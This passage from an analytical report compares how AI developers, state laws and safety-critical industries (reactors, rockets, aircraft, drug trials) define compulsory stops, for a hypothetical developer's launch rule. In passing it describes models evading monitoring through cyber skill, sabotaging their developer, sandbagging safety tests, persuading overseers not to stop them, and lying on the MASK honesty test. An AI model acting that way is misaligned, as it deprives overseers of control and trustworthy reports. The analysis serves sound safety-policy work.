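| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Nuclear and radiological weapons and autonomous replication are subjects for research; persuasion is outside the framework |
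| Google, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | The manipulation threshold is exploratory |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Developers must also look for other systemic risks |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | No fixed list; examples include autonomous weapons, self-replicating AI, AI in nuclear warfare, bioweapon design and mass surveillance | Governments would choose the lines |

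OpenAI's entry predates the rewrite the company announced in August 2026, but *Path to Astra* still used the old threshold for cyberattacks that September.

Biological weapons appear in every row, and the two developers that grade the hazard draw the line between grades in nearly the same place. Anthropic's lower grade covers help for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its upper grade covers a well-funded team that could create something as damaging as COVID-19 or worse by using the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI separates helping novices make known weapons from helping experts develop new ones, and its upper grade also includes a model that could run the whole process through laboratory equipment without a person. The grades are useful because they call for different safeguards,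 since filters that stop a lone student may not stop a team with millions of dollars.

Cyberattacks and automated research are on some lists partly because they could weaken protection against the other hazards. OpenAI warns that a model skilled at cyberattacks and able to act alone for long periods could get past the monitoring that the company relies on to control its other risks. Anthropic is concerned that automated AI research could bring on all the other listed threats very quickly. A developer that scored each hazard only by the deaths it was expected to cause directly would miss these reasons for a halt.

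Developers disagree most clearly about manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns it to other measures, including limits on political campaigning with its products. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, rejected that argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He pointed to OpenAI's earlier threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their interests. He accepted that society would have to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused the developer.

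Five months later, Google added manipulation to its list of hazards. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google agrees that this harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, but it treats those facts as reasons for lighter security rather than for leaving the hazard out, as OpenAI had done. Listing the hazard has affected Google's safety reporting. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) devotes more pages to manipulation than to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons combined.

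Mowshowitz is right about the extreme case. A model that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything could persuade the people in charge of stopping it not to, and the harm would be fast and hard to repair. Ordinary political persuasion is a weaker candidate for the short list, because a developer can watch for it after release and respond.

### Definitions of catastrophe in law

Two American states have set numerical thresholds for severity. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious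 crime without meaningful human oversight.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. It covered harm from the same four kinds of weapon and from crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The figure of 100 comes from the bill before those amendments.

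Both states' thresholds are far below OpenAI's. If a model acting alone carried out a cyberattack that hurt nobody but destroyed $20 billion of property, the damage would meet either state's financial threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's, which is hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic gives no number. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, with examples such as threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

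The invented developer should not copy California's figure into its halt rule. A four-week delay costs it $1.2 billion, more than the property damage that makes an incident catastrophic under the law. Halting to prevent a purely financial harm of that size would cost more than the harm, even if the harm were certain. The lower figure makes sense in a law that sets which risks a company must study and disclose, because studying a risk costs much less than halting for it. A company might reasonably halt for a hazard that could kill a few hundred people, so the developer should set a separate figure for deaths instead of relying on the dollar amount.

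### Why length matters

Every hazard on the list needs at least one trigger, and every trigger will sometimes raise a false alarm. Suppose each hazard has one trigger, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each launch. With four hazards, the chance of at least one false alarm per launch is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. With all forty of the staff's candidates, it is about 87%. A developer with ten major releases a year would face roughly two needless halts with the shorter list and nearly nine with the longer one. At $1.2 billion per halt, the annual cost would rise from about $2 billion to more than $10 billion, and the longer list would also make waivers routine.

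A short list is also easier to remember, and the oil and gas industry has acted on that idea. In 2018 the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) replaced its eighteen Life-Saving Rules for workers in dangerous jobs with nine, including one that requires authorisation before anyone overrides a safety control. IOGP reviewed its members' fatal accident reports and counted several hundred deaths over about ten years that following the nine rules might have prevented.

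This evidence supports the choice of topics better than it supports having nine rules. The count shows that the rules address common causes of death. To learn whether nine rules save more lives than eighteen, IOGP would need to compare sites that switched with similar sites that kept the longer list. The list also became shorter partly because IOGP combined rules. Earlier rules on seat belts, on speeding and phones, and on journey planning became parts of one driving rule, so drivers had as much to obey as before.

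AI developers can shorten their lists of hazards by replacing several specific hazards with a broad one such as "loss of control". The list looks simpler, but employees then have to work out what the heading includes, possibly in the week before a launch. False alarms also remain, because each danger under the heading still needs its own trigger. Merging is worthwhile when the same test and safeguards cover everything in the group.

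The method behind the Life-Saving Rules is also limited by its reliance on accident reports, which draw attention to events that kill often, usually one or two workers at a time. IOGP has separate guidance for the leaks and explosions that can destroy a whole installation, and the hazards that belong in an AI halt rule are more like those. Developers have no ten-year record for hazards such as AI-assisted pandemics, and OpenAI notes that preventing new kinds of severe harm may require safeguards before the harm has occurred. Choosing the hazards therefore depends on judgment about causes, and a company can be badly wrong about what it leaves out.

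### What short lists leave out

Anthropic's earlier policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its February 2026 revision dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund note that the company also removed its references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without making them a formal category. They add that the new policy did not explain either change, and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

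There is a reasonable case for that view of nuclear and radiological weapons. Anyone trying to build a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a model cannot supply, and a device that scatters radioactive material would probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic. But a model that made uranium enrichment much easier would undermine this case. Anthropic's entry on automated research could in principle cover such a model, since it mentions energy and weapons development, but the company's evaluations under that entry are currently limited to AI research. If Anthropic had published its reasons for removing the two hazards, outsiders could check whether those reasons still held.

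Omitting cyberattacks is harder to defend now that OpenAI has found a model at its critical level. Anthropic can still delay a model for reasons outside its list, and says it would strongly consider doing so to improve safety. But that leaves the decision to executives at the time.

Slow harms are usually left off the short list for a different reason. California's definition counts only the damage from a single incident, so a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not meet it, although together they cost twice the $1 billion threshold. Nor would a model that gradually makes people worse at their jobs or slightly biases millions of hiring decisions. No single launch causes most of the damage, so a developer would struggle to say which one it should have stopped.

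A harm meets OpenAI's fifth test if it is either instantaneous or irremediable. A gradual loss of human control over AI systems could therefore qualify even if it took years, provided nobody could reverse it. Harms that are both slow and repairable fail the test. A developer can usually correct these after release, but it should decide in advance who will measure them, because a feature that millions of people depend on is hard to withdraw.

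Developers have begun to keep a second list for hazards that do not yet justify a halt. OpenAI's second list is its research categories, which include a model's ability to underperform deliberately on safety tests. In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" for harms that would be significant but not severe, with proportionate safeguards. A second list lets a company keep its halt rule short without losing track of other hazards, but hazards can stay on it indefinitely if nobody has to reconsider them.

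The invented developer could let four hazards stop a launch: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks by a model acting alone, sabotage by its own models, and automated AI research that advances faster than its safeguards. Nuclear and radiological weapons and large-scale manipulation would go on the second list, each with a written reason and a finding that would move it to the first list. For nuclear weapons, that finding might be evidence that a model can help someone obtain the material as well as design the bomb.

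## How reactors, rockets, aircraft and drug trials define a compulsory stop

Once the invented developer has chosen its four hazards, it needs a trigger for each, an action the trigger requires, and someone who can make the company comply. Reactor operators, launch teams, airlines and drug researchers have worked under such rules for decades. Their rules specify details that AI safety frameworks mostly leave open, such as how many hours a company has to fix a fault before it must stop.

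### Reactors

Every American power reactor runs under technical specifications, which form part of its licence. The federal regulation *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* (eCFR) requires a plant's owner to derive them from the safety analysis it submitted to get the licence. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, describes a plant whose analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, which then becomes the limit in the specifications. An owner who wants a looser limit has to redo the analysis.

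The strictest entries in a reactor's technical specifications are safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications*, a template that owners of Westinghouse reactors adapt to their plants, gives a coolant pressure limit of 2,735 pounds per square inch, or 110% of the system's design pressure. If the pressure exceeds the limit while the reactor is running, the operators have one hour to bring it down and stop the nuclear reaction. The owner must then find the cause, and cannot restart the reactor until the NRC authorises it.

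A reactor should never reach the safety limit, because the regulation requires owners to choose automatic settings that correct a problem first. A reactor of this type normally runs at about 2,235 pounds per square inch, and automatic equipment typically shuts it down at about 2,385.

A plant may also have to stop because something is broken, even if nothing dangerous has happened. Limiting conditions for operation state the minimum equipment and performance a plant needs to run safely. For example, a plant's safety equipment normally draws electricity from the outside grid, and diesel generators take over if the grid fails. The template requires two connections to the grid and two working generators. If one generator fails, the operators have to meet these deadlines:

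| Time since they discovered the fault | What the operators must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Checked the grid connections, which they must then recheck every 8 hours |
| 24 hours | Shown that the other generator does not share the fault, or started it to prove that it works |
| 72 hours | Repaired the broken generator |
| 78 hours | If it is still broken, stopped the nuclear reaction |
| 84 hours | Cooled the reactor to a lower temperature, called hot shutdown |

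The deadlines shorten as more equipment fails. With both generators out, the operators have two hours to repair one. If three of the four power sources fail, they must start preparing to shut down within an hour, stop the reaction within seven hours and reach cold shutdown within 37 hours.

The 72-hour limit is a compromise that allows time for a quick repair without letting the owner run the plant on one generator indefinitely. The NRC wrote its standard specifications so that a plant's safety systems would still work after any single failure, and a plant with one broken generator no longer has that protection. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 30 years on average, and its remaining generator fails to start 2% of the time. The chance of both happening is about 1 in 180,000 over 72 hours, but about 1 in 1,500 over a year.

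Some owners may calculate a longer deadline from the plant's overall risk. The NRC describes a plant that had adopted a 30-day deadline. In November 2025, as the plant was finishing transformer maintenance, a contract worker touched live equipment and was killed. The accident also cut off power from the grid, and all three diesel generators started as designed.

The template's surveillance tests require operators to start each generator every 31 days and run it under load for at least an hour. Every 184 days it must reach full voltage within about 10 seconds, and every 18 months it must run for 24 hours. Plants can set different intervals under an approved programme. If a generator fails a test, the deadlines in the table begin.

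Skipping a test can have the same effect. Operators may run most tests up to 25% late. If they discover they have missed one, they get at least another 24 hours to run it, provided they have good reason to expect the equipment to pass. After that, they must treat the condition as not met. The invented developer could likewise treat an overdue biological test as failed, so that staff could not keep the 1 March launch date by running out of time to test.

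Operators have shut reactors down under these rules. Three Mile Island Alert's *Susquehanna shut down* (2011) reproduces an official notice about a Pennsylvania reactor whose operators put an emergency cooling system out of service when they closed a steam valve while looking for a leak. The fourteen-day limit started on 25 February, and the operators began a shutdown on 3 March, with nearly eight days left. At another Pennsylvania plant, Beaver Valley, a steam valve failed a planned test before startup. The operators could not complete the required actions in time, so they began a shutdown, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Beaver Valley Inoperable MSIV*.

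A required action can also be narrower than a full shutdown. NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 21, 2025* (2025) describes a plant where both emergency ventilation systems for the control room were out of service for ten minutes. The staff had to stop moving fuel and altering the reactor core.

### Legal exceptions for reactors

American law gives reactor owners two main ways to depart from these rules. One is an emergency exception, which dates from 1983, according to NRC's *Entergy Nuclear Operations, Inc.; FitzPatrick Nuclear Power Plant*. Operators may break a licence condition if they must act immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate action that the licence allows. NRC later clarified that at least a licensed senior operator must approve this, so someone on shift at the plant can decide without waiting for the company's executives.

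The other exception comes from the regulator. Under NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, the agency can decline to enforce a licence condition that a plant unexpectedly breaks for a short time if a shutdown would bring no health or safety benefit. The plant still violates its licence, and NRC tells its staff to consider penalties for whatever caused the problem. NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* shows only two notices for 2025, when the country had 94 operating plants.

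Neither exception lets an owner keep running just because a shutdown would be expensive. But a notice of discretion saves the owner money, so the arrangement works only if the regulator is willing to refuse one. TSTF, an industry group that proposes changes to the specifications, has also drafted a rule that would sometimes give owners longer before starting a shutdown, partly so that they could ask the NRC for relief (TSTF, 2021).

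The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved changes in 2026 that cut safety inspection resources by about 38%, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor rules in July 2026, which its chairman said would remove "unnecessary conservatism". The separate rules for newer reactor designs (Part 53 in the eCFR) still require an owner to shut down the reactor or take a permitted remedial action when a limiting condition is not met. That duty will be less effective if fewer inspectors check whether owners comply.

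### Rockets

Launch teams follow launch commit criteria, a list of conditions that must hold before a rocket leaves the ground. NASA's weather criteria for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket and Crew Dragon capsule forbid a launch if the sustained wind at 162 feet above the pad exceeds 30 miles per hour. The criteria also include restart conditions in the form of waiting times. After lightning within 10 nautical miles of the pad or flight path, the team must generally wait 30 minutes, and each new flash restarts the wait. The team must also wait 15 minutes if instruments within five nautical miles of the pad measure an electric field stronger than 1,500 volts per metre.

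Engineers learned from accidents that they needed such rules. A rocket and its exhaust can trigger lightning in clouds that would not have produced any on their own. Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice within a minute of its launch in 1969, and the crew recovered. In 1987 a strike disrupted the guidance computer of an uncrewed Atlas-Centaur rocket, which then broke up. Officials tightened the launch criteria afterwards.

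On 27 May 2020, the danger of lightning stopped SpaceX's first launch of astronauts about 17 minutes before liftoff. Officials expected the weather to clear roughly ten minutes after the planned launch time, but the capsule had to leave at an exact moment to reach the International Space Station, so the launch was delayed by three days. The launch team did not have to decide whether weather so close to the limit was good enough.

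Other criteria concern the rocket itself. In September 2022, NASA called off a launch of its uncrewed Artemis I mission because hydrogen was leaking where a fuel line joined the rocket. The limit was a hydrogen concentration of 4%, about the lowest at which the gas burns in air, and the leak reached two or three times that. NASA did not launch the mission until November.

Who may waive a criterion depends partly on who would be hurt. During the space shuttle programme, senior NASA managers could waive criteria that protected the mission, and they repeatedly waived a launch constraint on the booster seals before the Challenger disaster of 1986. An outside body usually has to approve exceptions to rules that protect the public. The US Space Force, which runs the launch range in Florida, required NASA to retest the batteries in Artemis I's self-destruct system every 20 days. NASA needed the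 Space Force's agreement to extend the interval to 25 days, and later to extend it again.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the risk that commercial launches pose to the public as a whole to 1 expected casualty in 10,000 launches. In December 2020 SpaceX asked the FAA to let it exceed the maximum public risk for a test of its Starship prototype. The FAA refused, and SpaceX launched anyway. The agency then suspended tests at the site that could affect public safety until the company had investigated and the FAA had approved its corrections. An outside enforcer does not always prevent a violation, but here it was able to halt testing afterwards.

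### Aircraft

Airliners often fly with something broken, because airlines could hardly operate if every faulty reading light grounded an aircraft. But mechanics under pressure to keep a flight on time should not have to decide for themselves which faults matter, so a minimum equipment list sets out most of those decisions in advance.

For each type of aircraft, the FAA approves a master list of equipment that may be out of service and the conditions for flying without it. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter but not looser, and submits it to the FAA for approval. Anything not listed that affects whether the aircraft can fly safely must work. This includes the engines, wings and landing gear, so a serious fault in one of them grounds the aircraft until mechanics repair it.

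Each fault on the list has a repair deadline. Airlines have three calendar days to repair a category B fault, ten for category C and 120 for category D, not counting the day the fault is recorded. If a pilot records a category B fault on 26 January, the airline must repair it by the end of 29 January. Category A faults have individual deadlines. An airliner with a broken flight data recorder, for example, may typically operate for three days of flying, provided its cockpit voice recorder works.

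Many entries also restrict how the aircraft flies. A Boeing 737 has two units that supply air to the cabin. With one out of service, the crew may generally fly only up to 25,000 feet, well below the usual cruising altitude. The lower altitude partly makes up for the missing unit, as the extra checks do when a reactor loses a generator.

An airline with the right authorisation can extend a category B or C repair deadline once, but it must tell the FAA within 24 hours. It cannot extend category A or D deadlines on its own. The captain can refuse an aircraft even if the minimum equipment list allows it to fly.

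The list works only if the airline understands the fault. Before Spanair Flight 5022 left Madrid in August 2008, mechanics found that a temperature probe was heating up on the ground, which it should have done only in flight. The list allowed flight without the probe's heater if no icing was expected, so they disconnected the heater. The pilots then tried to take off without extending the flaps, and the alarm that should have warned them did not sound. The crash killed 154 people. Investigators thought that a single faulty relay might have caused both the overheating and the silent alarm, though they could not prove it. The mechanics had found a list entry that matched the symptom, but it did not cover other equipment the same fault might have disabled.

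### Drug trials

Drug trial results vary by chance far more than hydrogen sensor readings do, which makes it harder to decide when to stop. Researchers want to stop a trial early if a treatment is clearly harmful or clearly better, since continuing would expose patients to the worse option. But the more often they check the results, the more likely they are to see a large difference that is due only to chance.

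Suppose a trial of 2,000 patients compares two equally good drugs, with half the patients on each drug and a 10% death rate on both. The researchers compare the deaths after every 400 patients. At each look they apply the usual 5% test, stopping the trial if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only 5% of the time. A single look has a 5% chance of stopping the trial wrongly. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that five equally spaced looks raise that chance to 14.2%, and ten raise it to 19.3%.

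In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a stopping boundary that keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5%. It requires very strong evidence early on and gradually relaxes. Statisticians measure a result in standard errors, and one standard error is the size of difference that chance typically produces. The ordinary test stops the trial at 1.96 standard errors. With five looks at the data, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k), which gives 4.56 standard errors at the first look, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04.

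The boundary is easier to picture in deaths. In this trial, one standard error is 6 deaths at the first look at the data and about 13 at the last.

| Look | Patients on each drug | Extra deaths on one drug that stop the trial, ordinary 5% test | Chance of a false stop by this look, ordinary test | Extra deaths that stop the trial, O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 12 | 5.0% | 28 |
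| 2 | 400 | 17 | 8.3% | 28 |
| 3 | 600 | 21 | 10.7% | 28 |
| 4 | 800 | 24 | 12.6% | 28 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 27 | 14.2% | 28 |

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary requires the same 28 extra deaths at every look. A gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance among the first 400 patients but much more likely among 2,000. At the end of the trial, the correction raises the requirement only from 27 extra deaths to 28.

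A strict stopping boundary is more dangerous if the new drug is harmful. With about 20 deaths expected on each drug by the first look, the new drug might have to kill more than twice as many patients as the old one before the trial stopped. Researchers can therefore set a looser boundary for harm than for benefit. The Women's Health Initiative, a trial of hormone treatment in 16,608 women after menopause, accepted a 5% chance of wrongly finding a given harm but only a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. An AI developer has even more reason to avoid missing a real danger, and should not copy a boundary designed mainly to prevent premature claims of success.

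Researchers usually leave reviews of interim data to an independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians with no financial stake in the result. The board can see which patients received which treatment, while the company running the trial normally cannot. In May 2002, the Women's Health Initiative's board found that the breast cancer results had crossed the trial's boundary for harm and that the overall risks of the combined hormone treatment exceeded its benefits. The board recommended stopping the treatment, and the organisers did so after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5.

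A board may advise continuing a trial after a result crosses the boundary if other evidence supports it, or advise stopping before any result does. The board generally only advises, and the trial's sponsor decides. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American drug trials, can order a halt, and an ethics committee can withdraw its approval.

Repeated testing can also produce a false pass. Suppose the invented developer's filters are too weak, but each round of testing has a 5% chance of missing the problem. If the company reruns the test until it gets a clean result, it has about a 23% chance of launching with weak filters within five independent rounds. The company should therefore set a limit on attempts in its rule and count the failed ones.

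### What the four systems have in common

The table sets out one rule from each system using the parts of a halt rule.

| System | Trigger | Required action | Who can allow an exception | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | A diesel generator is still broken after 72 hours | Stop the nuclear reaction within six more hours | The NRC, or a senior operator in an emergency | The generator works again |
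| Rocket | Lightning strikes within 10 nautical miles | Hold the countdown | The launch range or the FAA, where the rule protects the public | Usually 30 minutes without another strike |
| Aircraft | A category B fault is still unrepaired after three days | Keep the aircraft on the ground | The airline, once, if it tells the FAA | Mechanics repair the fault |
| Drug trial | Harm crosses the boundary at a scheduled look | The board recommends stopping | The sponsor, unless the FDA or an ethics committee overrules it | Regulators and the ethics committee accept a revised plan |

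In each case, experts set a threshold in advance, and someone can measure whether it has been crossed. That makes it hard for a manager to argue that 4.5% hydrogen is close enough to 4%. OpenAI's rule that risks must be "sufficiently minimized" before release leaves much more room for that kind of argument.

Each system also has a timetable. A reactor owner has 72 hours, an airline has three days, and a trial board reviews results on scheduled dates. Without a timetable, a company could admit a problem and promise to fix it while carrying on as before. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for training and testing also sets a deadline, but OpenAI enforces it on itself.

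Outside enforcement varies more than any other feature. The NRC can keep a reactor shut, while a trial board can only make a recommendation. Sponsors still have a strong reason to listen, because they can't sell the drug until the FDA accepts their results. An AI developer could set up its own advisory board, but the board would have less influence if no regulator's approval depended on how the company responded to its advice.

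### What the limits rest on

Engineers could set these numbers because they already knew a great deal about how things go wrong, such as the concentration at which hydrogen burns and how lightning damages a rocket. The Spanair crash shows how a limit can fail when the people applying it do not recognise the fault, and AI developers face this problem more often. They can measure how often testers get past a filter, but they do not yet know all the ways to get past it.

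Engineers estimate failure probabilities from long operating records. American power reactors had accumulated almost 4,000 years of operation by the end of 2025, according to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026). Those plants rely on 234 emergency diesel generators, and NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) says this type of machine has a proven record of reliability. From such a record, an engineer can estimate how often a generator fails to start and work out whether 72 hours is a reasonable deadline. A leading AI model may be in use for only months before its developer replaces it, so evidence about one model's safeguards may not apply to the next.

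The four systems also have a reasonably safe state to return to. An aircraft can stay at the gate, a rocket can stay on the pad, and patients can usually go back to standard treatment. Reactors are harder to make safe because the fuel keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake, but a tsunami then disabled most of the backup power for cooling, and three reactors melted down. A reactor's shutdown rules therefore also require certain equipment to keep working.

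Holding back an AI model is likewise safe only if the company keeps protecting it. Until the hypothetical developer repairs its filters, it must still guard the model against theft and control how its staff use it. It could set a fixed numerical limit, a deadline and an outside enforcer before 1 March, because these depend mainly on its board. But it cannot collect decades of failure data by then, so it should set its limits further from the danger than an engineer with a good operating record would need to.

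## Turning an AI hazard into a limit that can be tested

Under the hypothetical developer's biological trigger, release stops if people with basic scientific training get "significantly further" with the model than without it and testers can bypass the filters. Reactor operators don't have to interpret a phrase like "significantly further", because their limits are set in pressures and hours. To get closer to that precision, the developer has to turn the hazard into a scenario, identify the capability the scenario requires, and design a test with a score at which the launch stops.

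### From hazard to score

A scenario specifies who causes the harm and how. "A terrorist misuses the model" is too vague to test. The developer could instead imagine someone with an undergraduate science degree, little money and no accomplices, who spends six months trying to make a known pathogen with the help of the public product. A well-funded team would need its own scenario because it faces different obstacles.

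The developer then asks what stops this person today. Suppose its experts think that most such people could find published instructions but would fail in the laboratory, because they could not work out why an experiment had gone wrong. The developer would then measure how well the model helps with failed experiments. A written biology exam would be cheaper to run, but a model could get every answer right and still not help this person work out what went wrong.

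The test should resemble the obstacle as closely as safety allows. The developer might recruit 100 volunteers with the right background and ask them to complete a laboratory task on a harmless organism, half with the model and half without. The developer also has to decide what the group without the model may use. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, which would rule out any recent AI model, including one built into a search engine.

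Finally, the developer needs a score. Suppose the developer decides a model is too dangerous if it raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points. In the trial, 5 of the 50 volunteers without the model succeed, and 12 of the 50 with it. The success rate rises from 10% to 24%, but in groups this small, luck could account for much of the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from just below zero to about 28 points.

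If the rule is to halt when the trial shows that the model helps, the launch goes ahead, because the interval includes zero. If the rule is to halt unless the trial shows that the rise is below 10 points, the launch stops. The developer must choose the rule before the trial, because the choice affects how many volunteers are needed. With 50 volunteers in each group, even a model that gave no help would normally fail the stricter rule. If both groups succeeded exactly 10% of the time, the developer would need at least 70 volunteers in each to rule out a 10-point rise.

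The test also differs from the scenario in ways that adding volunteers would not fix. The volunteers work for days or weeks rather than months, on an organism that may be easier to handle, and they lack the motivation of someone determined to kill. The developer should therefore set the score below the level of help it fears.

A complete trigger measures the safeguards as well as the danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing each indicator of danger with an indicator of control, so that once a model reaches the danger threshold, the company must meet the control threshold or pause. The paper grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe"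 or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The grades cover the companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber capability covers scenarios in which a lone attacker breaks into military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions, which OpenAI restated in September 2026:

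- Without a person's help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working zero-day exploits for them.
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

OpenAI began with automated tests to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. This was weak evidence because the threshold concerns unknown flaws, and OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the test material during training. So the company built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.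 Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. Experts then gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

OpenAI concluded from all this evidence that Astra was at the Critical level. It did not publish a score that would have settled the matter, or say how many systems count as "many". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test on real software and hardware, in which Astra found and exploited several zero-days but solved none of the hardest challenges and left most of the medium and hard ones unsolved. An executive who wanted to launch on time could have argued that this was not yet "many hardened systems". Although the wording did not require this, OpenAI took the more cautious reading and delayed parts of Astra's development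 and release.

The invented developer could remove most of that discretion. Before training ends, outside experts could choose ten widely used systems with all current security updates installed. The trigger could be the model producing working zero-day attacks on any three of them. Three is arbitrary, but everyone would know whether the model had reached it.

The developer should not wait until the threshold looks close. When OpenAI adopted the wording in April 2025, a critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical level for cyberattacks sounded extremely high. OpenAI had a model at that level within seventeen months. Scores on a hacking exercise had already risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by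 planning as though every new model could reach "High", the level below Critical.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. One is for models to be able to fully replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, the models would have to be able to do all their work for $5 billion a year or less.

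The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of its rate. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, and because the gains compound, the total would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since research also depends on other things.

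The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

OpenAI's threshold for the same hazard, its Critical level for self-improvement, requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or AI that produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. If a generation normally takes 20 weeks, progress would meet Anthropic's speed threshold at 10 weeks per generation and OpenAI's at 4.

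Waiting to measure an acceleration also means the warning comes late. If models were improving 81-fold a year, they would improve about threefold during the three months a company might spend confirming that progress had sped up. Anthropic can act earlier because its definition covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one, but an expectation is easier to dispute. Waiting until models fully replace researchers could delay action even longer, since a model that did 95% of the researchers' work would not qualify. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

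### xAI's numerical limit

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, used a much simpler kind of threshold. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) covered malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control, its criterion for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on a test called MASK, as quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

MASK compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. A tester might first ask a factual question, then tell the model to act as a company spokesman who has a reason to deny the fact. A model that contradicts its earlier answer counts as dishonest. The result is a percentage that anyone with the test can reproduce.

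That percentage measures how often a model lies in situations like those in the test. It does not measure how much harm the lies could do, whether the model could sabotage its developer's work, or whether it would hide the sabotage. A model that told small lies in 60% of cases to play a role would fail, while one that lied only to conceal its own sabotage could score near zero and pass. According to the critique, MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The limit was also loose, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass.

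Even this limit did not stop a release. A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because the model was meant for programming rather than general use. That may have been a sensible reason for an exception, but the framework did not allow for one. xAI has since published new versions, including the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which adds cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as separate areas of risk.

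The number did have one advantage over OpenAI's wording, because outsiders could compare 71.9% with xAI's 50% limit and see at once that the company had exceeded it.

### The specification problem

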